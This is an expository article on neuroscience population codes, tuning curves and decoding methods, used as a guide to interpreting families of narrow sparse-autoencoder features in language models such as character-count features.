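# Population codes and tuning curves in neuroscience as a guide to reading families of narrow features in neural networks

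## Tuning curves, population codes and families of narrow features

A population code represents a quantity, such as a direction or a count, in the joint activity of many units, each of which typically responds to only part of the quantity's range. The head-direction system of rodents is a standard example. *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats* (Taube, Muller and Ranck, 1990) described cells that fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Different cells respond to different directions, so a large enough group covers all directions.

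Language models contain something similar. They process text as tokens, chunks of about a word or less. Much of the text they learn from has lines of a fixed width, so predicting where a line will break requires a running count of the characters on it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found ten features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to this count, each over its own range. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at 45 to 65. The ten together give the count over the whole line, which no single feature does.

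Neuroscientists have studied groups of tuned cells for decades. They have methods for measuring these groups and reading a value from them, and theories that explain their arrangement with a few parameters. How far this applies to features in artificial networks is a newer question, and much of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Tuning curves and tiling

The basic measurement is the tuning curve, which Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. The average matters because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the same stimulus appears. The simplest model of a tuned group gives every unit the same curve and shifts it along:

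r_i = f(s − s_i)

Here s is the value of the variable, r_i is the average response of unit i, and s_i is that unit's preferred value, where its curve peaks. The whole group shares the curve shape f, which is often a bell, f(u) = A exp(−u²/2σ²), where A is the height of the peak and σ sets the tuning width, the range over which the unit responds. For a circular variable, differences are measured around the circle, so 350° and 10° are 20° apart.

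Butts and Goldman describe a small population code in crickets, made up of four wind-sensitive neurons. Their tuning curves have nearly the same shape, like the top of a cosine wave, with peaks 90° apart. If we idealize these curves as cosines with negative values set to zero and peaks at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, a wind from 30° drives the first neuron at cos 30°, or 0.87 of its maximum, and the second at cos 60°, or 0.50. The other two are silent. The first neuron's response alone could also mean a wind from −30°, which would drive it just as strongly. The second neuron removes the ambiguity, because a wind from −30° would not drive it at all.

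That is one reason for tuning curves to overlap. Another is that a unit's response barely changes near the peak of its curve as the value moves, so the fine detail has to come from a neighbour on the steep side of its own curve. Units with flat responses and no overlap would show only which bin the value fell into. Covering a range with many overlapping curves that have different preferred values is called tiling. Head-direction cells tile the circle evenly. The review *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* describes roughly Gaussian curves and a population with no favoured direction.

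Real groups depart from the formula in several ways. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, notes that tuning curves are commonly either single-peaked or monotonic. A shifted bump fits only the single-peaked ones. The character-count features widen as the count grows, so each needs its own width, r_i = f((s − s_i)/w_i). Irregular curves are harder to fit. Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024), in *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, recorded inhibitory cells with irregular, often multi-peaked curves in the mouse postsubiculum, a brain region rich in head-direction cells. They could still decode the animal's heading accurately from the cells' joint activity. A population code therefore does not need narrow tuning, which mostly makes the code easier for a person to recognize.

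### Features and sparse autoencoders

At each token and layer, a network's internal state is an activation vector x, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2, an early, small language model). Single entries tend to respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for directions in the space of activation vectors instead. A feature, in this sense, is a direction d_i together with a strength z_i that has a value for every input.

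The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_n d_n = Σ z_i d_i, with few nonzero z_i

An encoder computes the strengths from x, setting most of them to zero. A decoder then sums the directions, each weighted by its strength, and adds a constant vector that the formula leaves out. In the version given in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), training minimizes the squared error between x and its reconstruction, plus an optional penalty that keeps the strengths sparse. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries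 of 8,192 directions on activation vectors of 512 numbers, with k at 64, 128 or 256.

A feature has a tuning curve just as a cell does. We get one by grouping a large set of tokens by the value of s and averaging z_i within each group. Gurnee and colleagues did this for character count, using a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Unlike a cell, a feature normally has the same activation every time the network receives the same text, so the spread around its average comes from other differences between the texts, not from noise.

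A feature family is a group of narrow features that respond to different ranges of the same variable. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that if each feature specializes in one stretch of a variable, a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with only a few features active on any input. This is a reason to expect such families, and it means they may result as much from the autoencoder's training as from the network under study.

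### Manifolds

A tuning curve describes a single unit. To describe n units together, *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) treats their responses as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The point moves as the variable s changes. If two units have sinusoidal tuning curves a quarter of a cycle apart, the point's coordinates are (cos s, sin s) and it moves around a circle.

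The four idealized cricket neurons trace a more crooked path. As the wind turns from 0° to 90°, the point moves along a quarter circle from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). The next 90° take it along another quarter circle to (0, 0, 1, 0), and so on back to the start. The loop bends through four dimensions, but one number, the wind direction, determines where the point lies on it. Such a smooth curve or surface is called a manifold. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that narrower tuning makes the curve bend more and spread over more dimensions.

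The same construction works for a language model. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors at each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten features are spaced along that curve. For most character counts, two features are active, and combining them gives the points in between. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as dual interpretations of one representation. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) had already argued for studying biological and artificial networks with the same geometric tools.

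In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) reserve the word "manifold" for structure that recurs across sessions, animals or splits of the data, has a shape that linear projections miss, and demonstrably constrains the activity. Bhalla and colleagues use it more loosely for curved, low-dimensional structures, and concede that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

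For a given noise distribution, a set of tuning curves determines the geometry of the manifold, but quite different families of tuned units can produce the same geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei argue that this is because rotating the whole cloud of points preserves every distance between them while changing the tuning curve along each axis.

### A list or a rule

There are two ways to describe a family of narrow features. One lists each feature's preferred value, width and height, which takes thirty numbers for ten features. The other names one variable, one curve shape and one rule for spacing. For a family that widens steadily, this might take five numbers: a starting point, a first gap, a growth rate, a height, and a ratio of width to gap. Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of the first, fragmented description a "complexity tax". They also warn that the second, geometric description takes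 a lot of researcher time and is straightforward mainly when the variable is already known.

Description length makes the comparison exact by counting the bits needed to state a model plus whatever the model leaves unexplained. A simple rule that fits badly gains nothing, because its errors also take bits to state. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies this measure to sparse autoencoders. Stating all 768 numbers of a GPT-2 activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits per token. A sparse code takes 1,405 bits, because it records only which features are active and how strongly.

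We can count bits the same way for a family. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, so that picking one out takes 14 bits, and two neighbours in a family are active. Stating both, with 7 bits for each strength, takes 2 × (14 + 7) = 42 bits. Naming the family (14 bits at most) and one of 150 character counts (a little over 7) takes about 21. This comparison is rough because it ignores the overall strength of the activity and any difference in the error left over. There is some evidence of such a saving in practice, at least for image models. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, grouped directions into small blocks, which separates which factor is present from where the input lies on it. Describing a vision model's activations took fewer bits with these blocks than with single directions.

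Being short is not enough, however. A useful description also has to preserve the value, the responses and the effect on behaviour.

The short description preserves the value if a decoder, a rule for estimating s from the activity, does about as well with it as with the full list. This test is weak on its own. Gurnee and colleagues could predict character count from the activations with a linear fit (R² of 0.985), even though the model's representation of the count is curved.

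Preserving the responses means predicting how strongly each feature activates at each value, ideally at values not used in the fitting. Irregular features make this difficult. Among features that respond to years, Bhalla and colleagues found many that peak every ten years, because they respond to the final digit, and others that encode the decade. One bump and one spacing rule would describe that group poorly, and ignoring the poor fit could leave out half of how the code works.

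The most demanding requirement is that moving the activation along the curve should change the network's output as a real change in the value would. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average at a different count, and the model's line-breaking changed accordingly. Without a test like this, a description could fit every response and still concern activity that the network never uses.

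### Neurons and dictionary features

The two cases differ mainly in where their units come from. Neurons are physical parts of the brain. Experimenters can misidentify them, since software has to sort the electrical spikes recorded by an electrode into putative cells, but the cells exist regardless of how the spikes are sorted. A dictionary feature comes from a second, separately trained model, and retraining that model may not produce the feature again.

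Lim and colleagues measured how often this happens in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. They trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, and counted a feature as stable if every other dictionary contained a direction close to it (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The share of stable features depended heavily on how many features were active at a time, a setting that researchers choose partly for convenience. It was about 64% with 64 active, about 56% with 128, and close to zero with 256.

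Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about three quarters of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared still spanned, as a group, a subspace that did recur. This suggests that different runs often learn different axes for the same region of activation space, which is consistent with Kriegeskorte and Wei's point about rotation.

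The curve underlying a feature family is therefore probably more trustworthy than the number of features on it or where they peak. A spacing rule fitted to one dictionary might describe that dictionary more than the network. However, both stability results concern whole dictionaries, and families tuned to a clear variable may be more stable. Gurnee and colleagues report that their character-count features recur in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting according to line width.

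### Kinds of evidence

Recordings show what individual units respond to, and decoding shows that their joint activity contains the encoded value, but neither shows that anything downstream uses it. Testing that requires perturbing the activity, either by silencing or driving cells in an animal or by steering a network, which means changing its internal activations while it runs.

Theory predicts how a family should look. Ring-attractor models derive a whole population's activity from one angle, and efficient-coding theory ties the spacing of tuning curves to how often each value occurs. Researchers can then test such ideas in trained networks, where, unlike in a rodent's brain, they can inspect every unit and connection.

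Fel and colleagues tested which methods could recover known shapes, such as circles, spheres and tori, from artificial activations made by adding the shapes together. For a typical shape, the best-matching feature of a standard sparse autoencoder explained about 53% of the variance, while their block-based methods explained 93 to 97%. However, the artificial data satisfied the assumptions behind the block-based methods, which may not hold for real activations.

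Controls test whether a result would have appeared anyway. Duszkiewicz and colleagues compared their cells' tuning with a time-reversed version of the data to see how much apparent tuning arises by chance. For dictionary features, the more worrying comparison is with an untrained network. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on randomly initialized language models still produced features with plausible-looking interpretations.

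## Recordings from cells tuned to direction, place, orientation and number

Neuroscientists usually measure tuning with a fine wire placed close enough to a neuron to pick up its spikes. They count the spikes while a variable changes, then divide the count at each value by the time spent at that value. This method has worked best for variables such as head direction, place, orientation and number. Even for these variables, the tuning curves often differ from the shifted copies of a single curve that the simplest model assumes.

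### Head direction

Taube and colleagues implanted bundles of ten wires in the postsubiculum of rats and recorded while the animals searched for food pellets in a grey cylinder 76 cm across. A white card on the wall was the only deliberate landmark. A camera tracked two small lights on the rat's head to record its position and heading 60 times a second. Of the 239 cells they recorded, 61 (about 26%) were head-direction cells. The detailed measurements come from 24 of these.

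A triangle described each tuning curve adequately, with firing rising linearly to the preferred direction and falling linearly on the other side. The triangle's base averaged 83° (range 57° to 118°), and most cells barely fired outside it. Later papers usually show a bell-shaped curve instead. These data do not firmly distinguish the two shapes, because sorting directions into 6° bins blunts a sharp peak and adds tails at the base.

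Taube and colleagues also divided the floor into 12 sections and plotted a separate curve for each. A cell's preferred direction hardly changed from one section to the next. The cell therefore doesn't simply fire whenever the rat faces the card, since the direction of the card changes as the rat moves. Twice, a single wire picked up a pair of head-direction cells, and their preferred directions differed by 96° in one pair and 150° in the other, so cells that are close together in the tissue can have very different preferred directions.

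The share of cells tuned to direction depends partly on where the electrode ends up. Preston-Ferrer, Coletta and colleagues (2016), in *Anatomical organization of presubicular head-direction circuits*, recorded from much the same region while passively rotating awake rats. The direction-tuned cells were mainly pyramidal cells in layer 3, and the layer 2 cells showed no direction tuning. Tuning width also varies between regions. *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* reports that head-direction cells in the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, have tuning curves about 68° wide at half their height. The average triangular tuning curve in the postsubiculum is only about 42° wide at half its height.

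The share also depends on the test for calling a cell tuned. A common measure is the mean vector length:

MVL = √[(Σ F_k cos θ_k)² + (Σ F_k sin θ_k)²] / Σ F_k

Here F_k is the firing rate in direction bin k, and θ_k is the direction of that bin. The measure is 1 for a cell that fires in only one direction and 0 for a cell that fires equally in all directions. *Intrinsic Bipolar Head-Direction Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex* (2024) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the values from shuffled data. The measure suits cells with one peak, but a cell with two equal peaks on opposite sides of the circle also scores 0, however strongly its firing depends on direction.

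### Place

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971, after recording 76 units in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. Eight of the units fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of the testing platform and facing a particular direction. On this slim evidence, they proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map of space. Many later recordings supported the basic observation.

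The tuning curve of a place cell is a surface showing its firing rate at each point on the floor, and the area where the cell fires is its place field. In the textbook picture, each cell has one small, hill-shaped field, and different cells have fields in different places. That picture is due in large part to the small size of the enclosures, many of them a metre or less across. When André Fenton and colleagues (2008) recorded rats in a larger chamber, many cells had several irregularly arranged fields, and the fields were bigger.

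Tamir Eliav and colleagues (2021) recorded from bats as they flew along a 200-metre tunnel. Place fields ranged from 0.6 to 32 metres in length. A single cell typically had several fields, and its largest was up to twenty times as long as its smallest. Such a cell has no single preferred value or tuning width, so the formula r_i = f(s − s_i) cannot describe it.

Dylan Rich, Hua-Peng Liaw and Albert Lee (2014) recorded cells in rats on a 48-metre track and found that each cell seemed to have its own propensity to form place fields. Given that propensity, the fields fell roughly at random along the track. A few parameters may therefore describe the statistics of the whole population, but they do not give the position of any particular field.

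### Orientation

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered orientation tuning in the late 1950s, in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They projected spots and bars of light onto a screen and listened to the spikes of one cell at a time. Many cells responded poorly to diffuse light but vigorously to a bar at a certain angle in a small part of the visual field. In their 1962 paper, they classified 233 cells as "simple", meaning that the exact position of the bar matters, and 70 as "complex", meaning that the cells tolerate some change of position.

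Most cells in this area have some preference for orientation, a much larger share than in the other three cases. However, in the layer of monkey visual cortex that receives most of the input from the thalamus, many cells respond about equally to all angles. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) describes graded tuning curves as ubiquitous in the neocortex, particularly in visual areas.

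Hubel and Wiesel mostly judged tuning by ear and eye. Later researchers measured it with drifting gratings, and Russell De Valois, William Yund and Norva Hepler (1982) found a median width of about 40° at half height in macaques. Cells varied from ones that responded to a range of less than 10° to ones with no orientation preference. A bar looks the same after half a turn, so orientations repeat every 180°. A curve 40° wide therefore covers over a fifth of the possible orientations, while a head-direction curve of nearly the same width covers about an eighth of the possible headings.

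Orientation cells differ from head-direction cells in their layout. Neighbouring cells in cats and monkeys usually prefer similar angles, and the preferred angle tends to shift gradually as an electrode moves sideways through the cortex. They also show a simple kind of dependence on a second variable. Raising the contrast of a grating makes the curve taller but leaves its width about the same, which gives approximately

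r_i = g(c) f(θ − θ_i)

where c is the contrast, θ the orientation, and g a function that rises with contrast. A change in one cell's firing could thus come from either variable, and separating them takes a comparison between cells, as the later section on decoding explains.

### Number in monkeys

Number is a more abstract variable, since dots of any size in any arrangement can have the same count. Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, used a matching task in which monkeys saw one to five dots, waited a second, and then had to release a lever when a display with the same number appeared. Control displays prevented the monkeys from relying on features such as total area or density. Of 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex, 131 (37%) were tuned to number while the first display was on the screen, and 111 (32%) were tuned to it during the wait.

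Each tuned cell fired most for one number and less and less for numbers further away. The curves were wider for larger preferred numbers, and they fell more gently towards high numbers than towards low ones. Both effects largely disappeared when Nieder and Miller plotted the curves on a logarithmic axis.

The reason is that equal distances on a logarithmic axis are equal ratios. Suppose every cell has the same symmetric curve on that axis:

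r_i = f(log s − log s_i) = f(log(s/s_i))

A cell that prefers 4 then responds equally to 2 and 8, because 2 is half of 4 and 8 is double. On an ordinary axis, 2 is two steps below the peak and 8 is four steps above it, so the upper side of the curve looks stretched. A cell that prefers 2 responds equally to 1 and 4. Its curve covers half the range, so curves on the ordinary axis widen in proportion to the preferred number.

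Widening alone would not have ruled out a rival account, in which the curves are symmetric on the ordinary axis and grow wider with the preferred number, r_i = f((s − s_i)/(k s_i)), where k is a constant. A cell that prefers 4 would then respond equally to 2 and 6. Only the lopsidedness of the curves on that axis separates the two accounts. The widening of the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku would also fit either formula.

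To decide between them, Nieder and Miller fitted a symmetric bell to the curves on four axes. During the first display, the average fit (R²) was 0.72 on the linear axis, 0.83 and 0.86 on two moderately compressed axes, and 0.89 on the logarithmic axis. The width of the fitted bell was also nearly constant on the logarithmic axis. These differences were consistent but small, and each curve was based on only five numbers, so the evidence for some compression is stronger than the evidence for an exact logarithm.

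Nieder and Merten (2007), in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, extended the range to 30 dots. Of 519 prefrontal cells, 150 (29%) showed tuning during the first display. Their preferred numbers covered the whole range, with 1 the most common and higher numbers progressively rarer. Compressed axes again gave better fits than the linear one, although no compressed axis was significantly better than another. Efficient-coding theory addresses why a population might spread its preferences and widths in this way.

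More recent work has found tuning to the number of actions an animal is about to perform. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder, 2026), two monkeys saw either dots or an Arabic numeral and then had to release a handle that many times. The recordings came from the ventral intraparietal area, a parietal region already known for cells tuned to the number of things seen. While the monkeys were planning, 85 of 247 cells (34%) responded selectively to the coming number, whether it had been shown as dots or as a numeral. Most were selective for only part of the planning period, at times that differed from cell to cell, so the tuning curve of such a cell applies only to a particular stretch of time.

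### Number in people

Single-neuron recordings in people come from patients with epilepsy, whose doctors implant electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of nine patients doing simple sums. The quantities, from 1 to 5, appeared as dots or numerals.

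About 16% of the neurons responded selectively to the number of dots, and their responses declined gradually on either side of the preferred number. Only 3% were selective for numerals, and their curves were sharper, dropping abruptly to a similar level for every other number. Six neurons were selective in both formats, more than expected by chance, but dots and numerals mostly engaged different cells. In the monkeys' parietal cortex, by contrast, Seidler and colleagues found a code for planned movements that largely carried over from dots to numerals. The tasks and brain areas differed too much for these results to show a clear difference between species.

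In 2023 Kutter and colleagues reported that neurons respond differently to small and large numbers, using recordings from 17 patients who judged whether a number was odd or even. People can usually tell at a glance how many things there are up to about four, and beyond that they estimate. The patients likewise made hardly any errors with up to four dots, and more errors as the number grew beyond that. According to the University of Bonn, the neurons for small numbers are more selective because an additional mechanism suppresses their firing for neighbouring numbers, and the researchers found no such mechanism for five and above.

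The university also says that a cell for three inhibits the cells for two and four. A drop in firing is not enough to support this claim, since the recordings do not show which cells caused it. But the difference between small and large numbers also appears in the population as a whole. In *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same 801 neurons and recall the earlier finding that activity for 1 to 4 was separate from activity for 5 to 9. They also found a gap between activity for 1 to 4 and activity for an empty display. Of the 121 neurons selective for the number of dots, 25 preferred zero, about twice as many as for any other number.

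A single curve shape on a logarithmic axis cannot easily fit such a break, and zero has no logarithm. Nieder and Merten saw no break in their monkeys, whose performance followed the same rule for small and large numbers. It is unclear whether species, task or brain region explains the discrepancy. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* (2026) notes that recordings from human neurons come only from neurological patients and a small set of predefined regions. Brain imaging avoids both problems and can reveal maps of preferred number for sounds as well as sights, but it measures neural activity indirectly and pools many neurons at each point.

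### Cells that rise or fall with number

Cells can also encode number by firing steadily more or steadily less as it grows, rather than by firing most for one preferred number. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) reports recordings from 57 cells in a different part of the monkey parietal cortex. Each cell responds to a limited region of the visual field, and the experimenters placed between 2 and 32 dots inside that region. The number of dots affected the firing of 35 cells (61%). In a separate test for a steady trend, 14 cells fired more as the number grew and 17 fired less.

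The monkeys only had to look at a target elsewhere on the screen. The number of dots signalled the size of the reward, and the expected reward might itself have changed the firing. To rule this out, Roitman and colleagues varied which number signalled the ordinary reward and which numbers signalled a larger one. The response to a given number stayed about the same.

Such a code has precedents. Dieterich, Glasauer and Brandt (2018) explain in *Why acute unilateral vestibular midbrain lesions rarely manifest with rotational vertigo* that the cells supplying the head-direction system with information about turning mostly work this way. Their firing rises with the speed of a turn in one direction and falls with the speed of a turn in the other. In principle, one such cell can give the speed of a turn, whereas a heading requires several head-direction cells.

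The two number codes could be successive stages of one process. In several models that Roitman and colleagues discuss, units that add up the items feed other units that each respond most to a particular total. Recordings from pigeons are consistent with this. In *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded from a visual area upstream of an association area with peaked number tuning. The cells they classed as selective for number tended to fire either more or less as the number increased. However, they sorted these cells by overall trend, which could hide a modest peak in the middle of the range, and they tested only the numbers 1 to 5.

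Peaked and monotonic codes are hard to tell apart when the range of numbers tested is short. If a cell prefers the lowest number tested, its response can only fall as the number increases, and if it prefers the highest, its response can only rise. Of the 85 planning cells that Seidler and colleagues classed as tuned, 40 preferred one movement and 12 preferred five, so over half would look the same if they were monotonic. The best evidence for peaks comes from cells that prefer numbers well inside a wide range, like those of Nieder and Merten. Roitman and colleagues also used a wide range, but only five of their 35 number-sensitive cells responded most to a number in the middle.

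### How far the cells differ from identical copies

Even the head-direction cells, which come closest to the ideal, have tuning curves that differ considerably in height. Taube and colleagues measured peak rates from 6 to 115 spikes per second. The curves were symmetric on average, but one side of an individual curve could be up to about 1.7 times as steep as the other. Preferred numbers are unevenly distributed, and brain imaging also suggests this. *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number* (2025) found that, between 1 and 5, higher preferred numbers took up less of the cortical surface.

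Adding parameters, such as a separate height for each cell, can account for such differences. Mixed selectivity, in which a cell responds to several variables at once, is harder to describe when the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose a cell fires more for larger numbers in one task and less for them in another. Its tuning curve for number, averaged over both tasks, could be flat, and an experimenter might discard the cell as untuned.

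Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued that such cells are useful to the brain. For example, suppose a downstream cell should fire when exactly one of two binary variables, a and b, is 1. If every input cell responds to a, to b, or to a weighted sum of the two, no weighted sum of their activity can be high for both (0,1) and (1,0) but low for both (0,0) and (1,1), because the two pairs of outputs must have the same total. Adding a cell that responds to the product ab makes this possible, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise.

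Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 prefrontal cells from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two pictures and use it in one of two ways. Many cells responded to combinations of picture, position in the sequence and task, and their responses were not simply the sum of each factor's separate effect. As a result, the population's activity varied along many dimensions, but along fewer when the monkeys made mistakes.

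Number cells can also have mixed tuning. In *Neural Dynamics of Numerical Cognition*, prefrontal and parietal neurons of monkeys doing a number-matching task responded both to number and to whether the number was familiar from earlier in the trial. *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared the same human neurons in spatial and memory tasks and found that what they represented could change. Bayones and colleagues conclude that single-cell tuning curves remain among the most direct descriptions of many sensory systems, but that responses in higher-order areas are often hard to interpret one cell at a time.

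Place cells can change their tuning completely when an animal enters a different environment, which neuroscientists call remapping. Robert Muller and John Kubie (1987) moved rats between a cylinder and a rectangular box. The position of a cell's field in one enclosure did not help predict where the cell would fire in the other, or whether it would fire at all. Charlotte Alme and colleagues (2014) tested rats in eleven rooms and found that each room had a largely distinct set of active place cells and fields. In a milder form of remapping, the fields stay where they are and only the firing rates change.

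*Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats. II* (1990), the companion to the first report by Taube and colleagues, tested how head-direction cells respond when the surroundings change, and many others have since repeated such tests. *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* reports that moving a landmark around the wall normally turns the cells' preferred directions by almost the same angle. However, in *The stimulus control of local enclosures and barriers*, the preferred directions of 30 head-direction cells usually followed a card that moved by 90°, but some turned less when a barrier moved.

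To the extent that the cells' preferred directions s_i rotate together, adding one angle to every s_i updates the description of the whole population. No rule this simple is known for place cells that remap between unrelated rooms, so each room may need its own list of place fields.

### The choice of variable and its use

The experimenter chooses the variable on the horizontal axis of a tuning curve, and other variables that change with it could produce the same curve. Experimenters can rule out alternatives, as Taube and colleagues did with the card, but only the ones they think to test.

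Head direction needed a broader definition to cover movement in three dimensions. In the original recordings, firing depended on the horizontal direction of the head, and tilting it up or down made no difference. Horizontal direction is hard to define for a rat climbing a vertical wall. *A dual-axis rotation rule for updating the head direction cell reference frame* tested 19 cells in rats that climbed the walls of a box. Fifteen cells were directional on two opposite walls, and the other four on only one of them. The proposed rule combines turns of the head about its own vertical axis with turns of that axis around the direction of gravity. On a flat floor, this rule gives the same answer as a compass heading, so recordings made there cannot distinguish the two.

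The same problem arises with number. Both of Seidler and colleagues' monkeys succeeded on roughly 90% of trials or more when instructed to make one movement, but on fewer than half when instructed to make five. A cell that fires most for the number one might therefore partly reflect a confident expectation of reward.

The other open question is whether the animal uses the signal. *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* recorded from monkeys that had never learned a number task, but found parietal and prefrontal cells with preferred numbers. The monkeys in Roitman and colleagues' experiment got their reward whether or not they paid attention to the dots. In both experiments, the cells carried information about number that the task did not require.

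Better evidence comes from trials in which Seidler and colleagues' monkeys made too many or too few movements. On those trials, the number that a decoder read from the parietal cells tended to be wrong in the same direction, so the cells' activity matched what the monkey was about to do more closely than what it had seen. But the mistake could have arisen elsewhere in the brain and reached both the parietal cells and the hand, and only perturbing the cells could rule that out.

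## Decoding a value from many tuned cells

Three decoders recur in the neuroscience literature: the population vector, maximum likelihood and Bayesian decoding. All three rely on previously measured tuning curves, and they differ in how much weight they give each cell's spikes.

One example will do for all of them. Suppose 36 head-direction cells have preferred directions 10° apart around the circle. Each has a Gaussian tuning curve with width σ = 20° and a peak of A = 4 spikes per time window. The animal faces 90°, and in one window eight cells fire 20 spikes between them while the rest stay silent:

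| Preferred direction | 50° | 60° | 70° | 80° | 90° | 100° | 110° | 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average spikes when facing 90° | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Spikes in this window | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

### The population vector

The population vector treats each cell as an arrow that points in the cell's preferred direction s_i and is as long as its spike count n_i. Adding the arrows tip to tail gives

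P = (Σ n_i cos s_i, Σ n_i sin s_i)

and the direction of P is the estimate. In the example P is (1.16, 19.09), which points to 86.5°, an error of 3.5°.

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, applied this method to arm movements. They trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others, spread around it in three dimensions, and recorded 282 cells in the motor cortex. For 224 of them (79%), the firing rate fitted a cosine:

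d = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's baseline, and k is the depth of its tuning. Cosine tuning is so broad that nearly every movement changes the firing of nearly every cell. The length of each arrow was d − b, so a cell firing below its baseline pushed the sum away from its preferred direction.

The population vector missed the true direction by 15.8° on average, and by 7.2° to 21.9° depending on the target. In a second monkey, with only 12 usable cells, the average error was 30.4°. Random sets of 12 cells from the first monkey gave about the same error (29.7°), so the larger error probably came from having fewer cells.

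Adding arrows does not depend on cosine tuning. In *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) proved that the population vector points, on average, in exactly the right direction if the preferred directions are spread uniformly, each curve is symmetric around its peak, and quantities such as b and k are unrelated to the preferred direction.

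Real samples only approximate these conditions. In the 1988 data from 475 cells, using raw firing rates as the arrow lengths gave an average error of 34.1°. Subtracting each cell's mean rate first reduced the error to 16.1°. In the ideal case, the subtraction would make no difference because the mean rates of cells with opposite preferences would cancel.

Uneven preferred values are the more serious problem, because they bias the estimate. Suppose in the example every preferred direction from 100° to 260° had two cells instead of one. When the animal faced 90°, the extra cells would pull the population vector to almost 96° on average, and longer recordings would not remove the error. Such unevenness occurs in the mouse's primary visual cortex, where more cells prefer horizontal than vertical orientations, according to *Rational inattention in mice*.

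### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood asks which value of s would make the observed spike counts most probable. This requires a model of the noise, and the usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a given average rate. If f_i(s) is the average count of cell i at value s, the probability of n_i spikes is

P(n_i | s) = f_i(s)^{n_i} exp(−f_i(s)) / n_i!

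If the cells' noise is independent, the probabilities multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L(s) = Σ n_i log f_i(s) − Σ f_i(s) + constant

The estimate is the value of s that makes this sum largest. The first term is large for values at which the active cells normally fire a lot. The second term lowers the sum for values at which the whole group should have fired more than it did.

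When identical Gaussian curves tile the circle evenly, the second term is practically the same everywhere. The first reduces to −Σ n_i (s − s_i)²/2σ², plus a constant, and its maximum is the average of the preferred directions weighted by spikes:

ŝ = Σ n_i s_i / Σ n_i = 1,730/20 = 86.5°

A heading of 86.5° makes the observed counts about 1.4 times as probable as the true heading of 90° does, and about 900 times as probable as 70° does.

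The population vector gave the same answer, but the two methods' results differ when the group is less regular. If there are twice as many cells between 100° and 260°, the second term penalizes headings in that range just enough to offset the extra spikes.

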